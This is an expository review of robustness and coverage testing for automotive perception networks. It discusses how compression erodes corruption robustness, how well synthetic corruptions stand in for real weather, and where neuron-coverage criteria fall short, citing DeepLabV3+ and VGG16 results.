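Compressing a network to fit a car's computer can undo the work on robustness. Varghese, Hümmer and colleagues examine the problem in *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness*. They prune the weights with the smallest magnitudes and train the rest further to recover accuracy. They also quantize the network, rounding each weight to one of 256 evenly spaced values, so that 8 bits are enough to store it. If the weights in a group lie between θ_min and θ_max, the spacing is

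(θ_max − θ_min) / 255.

One method in the book compresses the network while training it to resist corruptions. For each training image, the program makes several copies with random mixtures of changes, such as blur, altered colours or spatter. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean image and its copies. The program also rounds the weights at every step, so that training can compensate for the rounding errors, and prunes a few more weights after each pass through the data.

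They tested DeepLabV3+ on 441 Cityscapes images, clean and with several strengths of noise and blur. The compressed versions below have lost 30% of their prunable weights:

| Treatment | Size | mIoU, clean | mIoU, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 237 MB | 69.8% | 44.0% |
| Robust training only | 237 MB | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Pruning and quantization only | 52 MB | 62.6% | 35.8% |
| Robust training, then pruning and quantization | 52 MB | 64.3% | 37.1% |
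| Pruning, then robust training, then quantization | 52 MB | 64.8% | 43.4% |
| All together | 52 MB | 68.1% | 52.5% |

The network that was trained for robustness and then compressed ended up less robust than the untreated one. A likely reason is that the training after pruning used only the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. A team that measures robustness before compressing the network would therefore put a misleading result into its safety case, so it has to test the version that will run in the car.

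Combining all the techniques preserved most of the robustness at less than a quarter of the size, though Varghese and colleagues acknowledge a small loss of accuracy on clean images. Most of the reduction in size comes from quantization, since storing 8 bits instead of the usual 32 makes a network four times smaller. Quantization also cut the running time from 5.23 to 2.66 seconds on a server processor, but this is weak evidence of speed in a vehicle.

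The test corruptions differed from the training corruptions, but training included one type of blur, so the blurred test images were not entirely new to the network. None of the test corruptions represented weather.

### Artificial and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks' performance under artificial disturbances predicts their performance under real ones. It tests many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, first on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption and then on ACDC, a collection of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The networks' average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.76.

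Artificial disturbances predicted performance in some real conditions much better than in others. The correlation between performance in artificial and real snow was 0.87, but for fog it was only 0.35. Between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes, it was 0.27. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can reliably replace real bad weather when comparing networks, and that researchers need not photograph it. That conclusion goes too far for a safety case, because a high correlation helps an engineer choose the better of two networks but doesn't show how well either will work in fog. The study also doesn't test whether training against artificial corruptions, as Varghese and colleagues do, improves results in real weather.

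Networks trained on rendered images also perform poorly in real weather. *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports results for DeepLabV3+ networks trained on rendered images that two older methods, CycleGAN and MUNIT, had restyled to look like ACDC. The networks reached an mIoU of only 34.0% (CycleGAN) and 36.4% (MUNIT) on ACDC, and an IoU for people of 32.1% and 35.9%.

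### When coverage misleads

Developers need to know when a network has been tested enough for release. Driving enough distance to settle this is too expensive, so researchers have looked for a stopping rule based on activity inside the network. One such rule uses neuron coverage, the share of neurons that give a non-zero output for at least one test image. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where developers check that their tests have run every line of code.

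Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues examine coverage testing in *The Good and the Bad*, starting with a short program that shows how such a check can fail. The program has two optional steps, one for inputs above 2 and one for inputs below 4. Together, the inputs 1 and 5 run every line and return 4 and 1. The input 3 triggers both steps and returns −16, which a tester who stopped at full coverage would miss.

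Pairwise coverage is meant to catch such combinations. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, it checks whether the tests have produced all four cases: both active, both inactive, and each active without the other. This is much more demanding because VGG16, a common image classifier, has about 316,000 neurons by the book's count but 8.2 billion such pairs.

Single-neuron coverage has the opposite problem. When Gannamaneni and colleagues trained VGG16 on small photographs, a few test images were enough to reach high coverage. Images of random noise raised coverage more than real photographs did, so higher coverage does not necessarily mean better tests.

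To find out whether full coverage is possible, the researchers built a network small enough to analyse completely. It takes four numbers between −1 and 1 and counts how many are positive, with 99.5% accuracy. Its three hidden layers have 12, 10 and 6 neurons, 28 in total. These form 180 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, with four cases for each pair, or 720 cases overall. For each case, a solver looked for an input that would produce it or a proof that none exists.

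Six tests activated every neuron when the inputs could be any numbers. When inputs were restricted to the range from −1 to 1, which represents the operational design domain, the solver proved that some neurons could never activate. Pairwise coverage took 39 tests without the restriction and 47 with it, and stayed below 100% in both cases.

A tester who insists on full coverage will thus tend to test inputs the network was never meant to handle. When the solver could choose any input values to switch every neuron both on and off, seven of its ten tests lay outside the permitted range. The network's error on those seven was at least ten times the largest error in training, but errors outside the range don't measure how well the network performs within it.

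For the small network, the solver can be used to determine whether an uncovered case is merely missing a test or is impossible to test. Solvers of this kind cannot handle the networks used in cars, where the boundary of the operational design domain is also often unclear. If coverage stops at 97%, the tester cannot tell whether more images could cover the remaining 3% or whether no suitable images exist.
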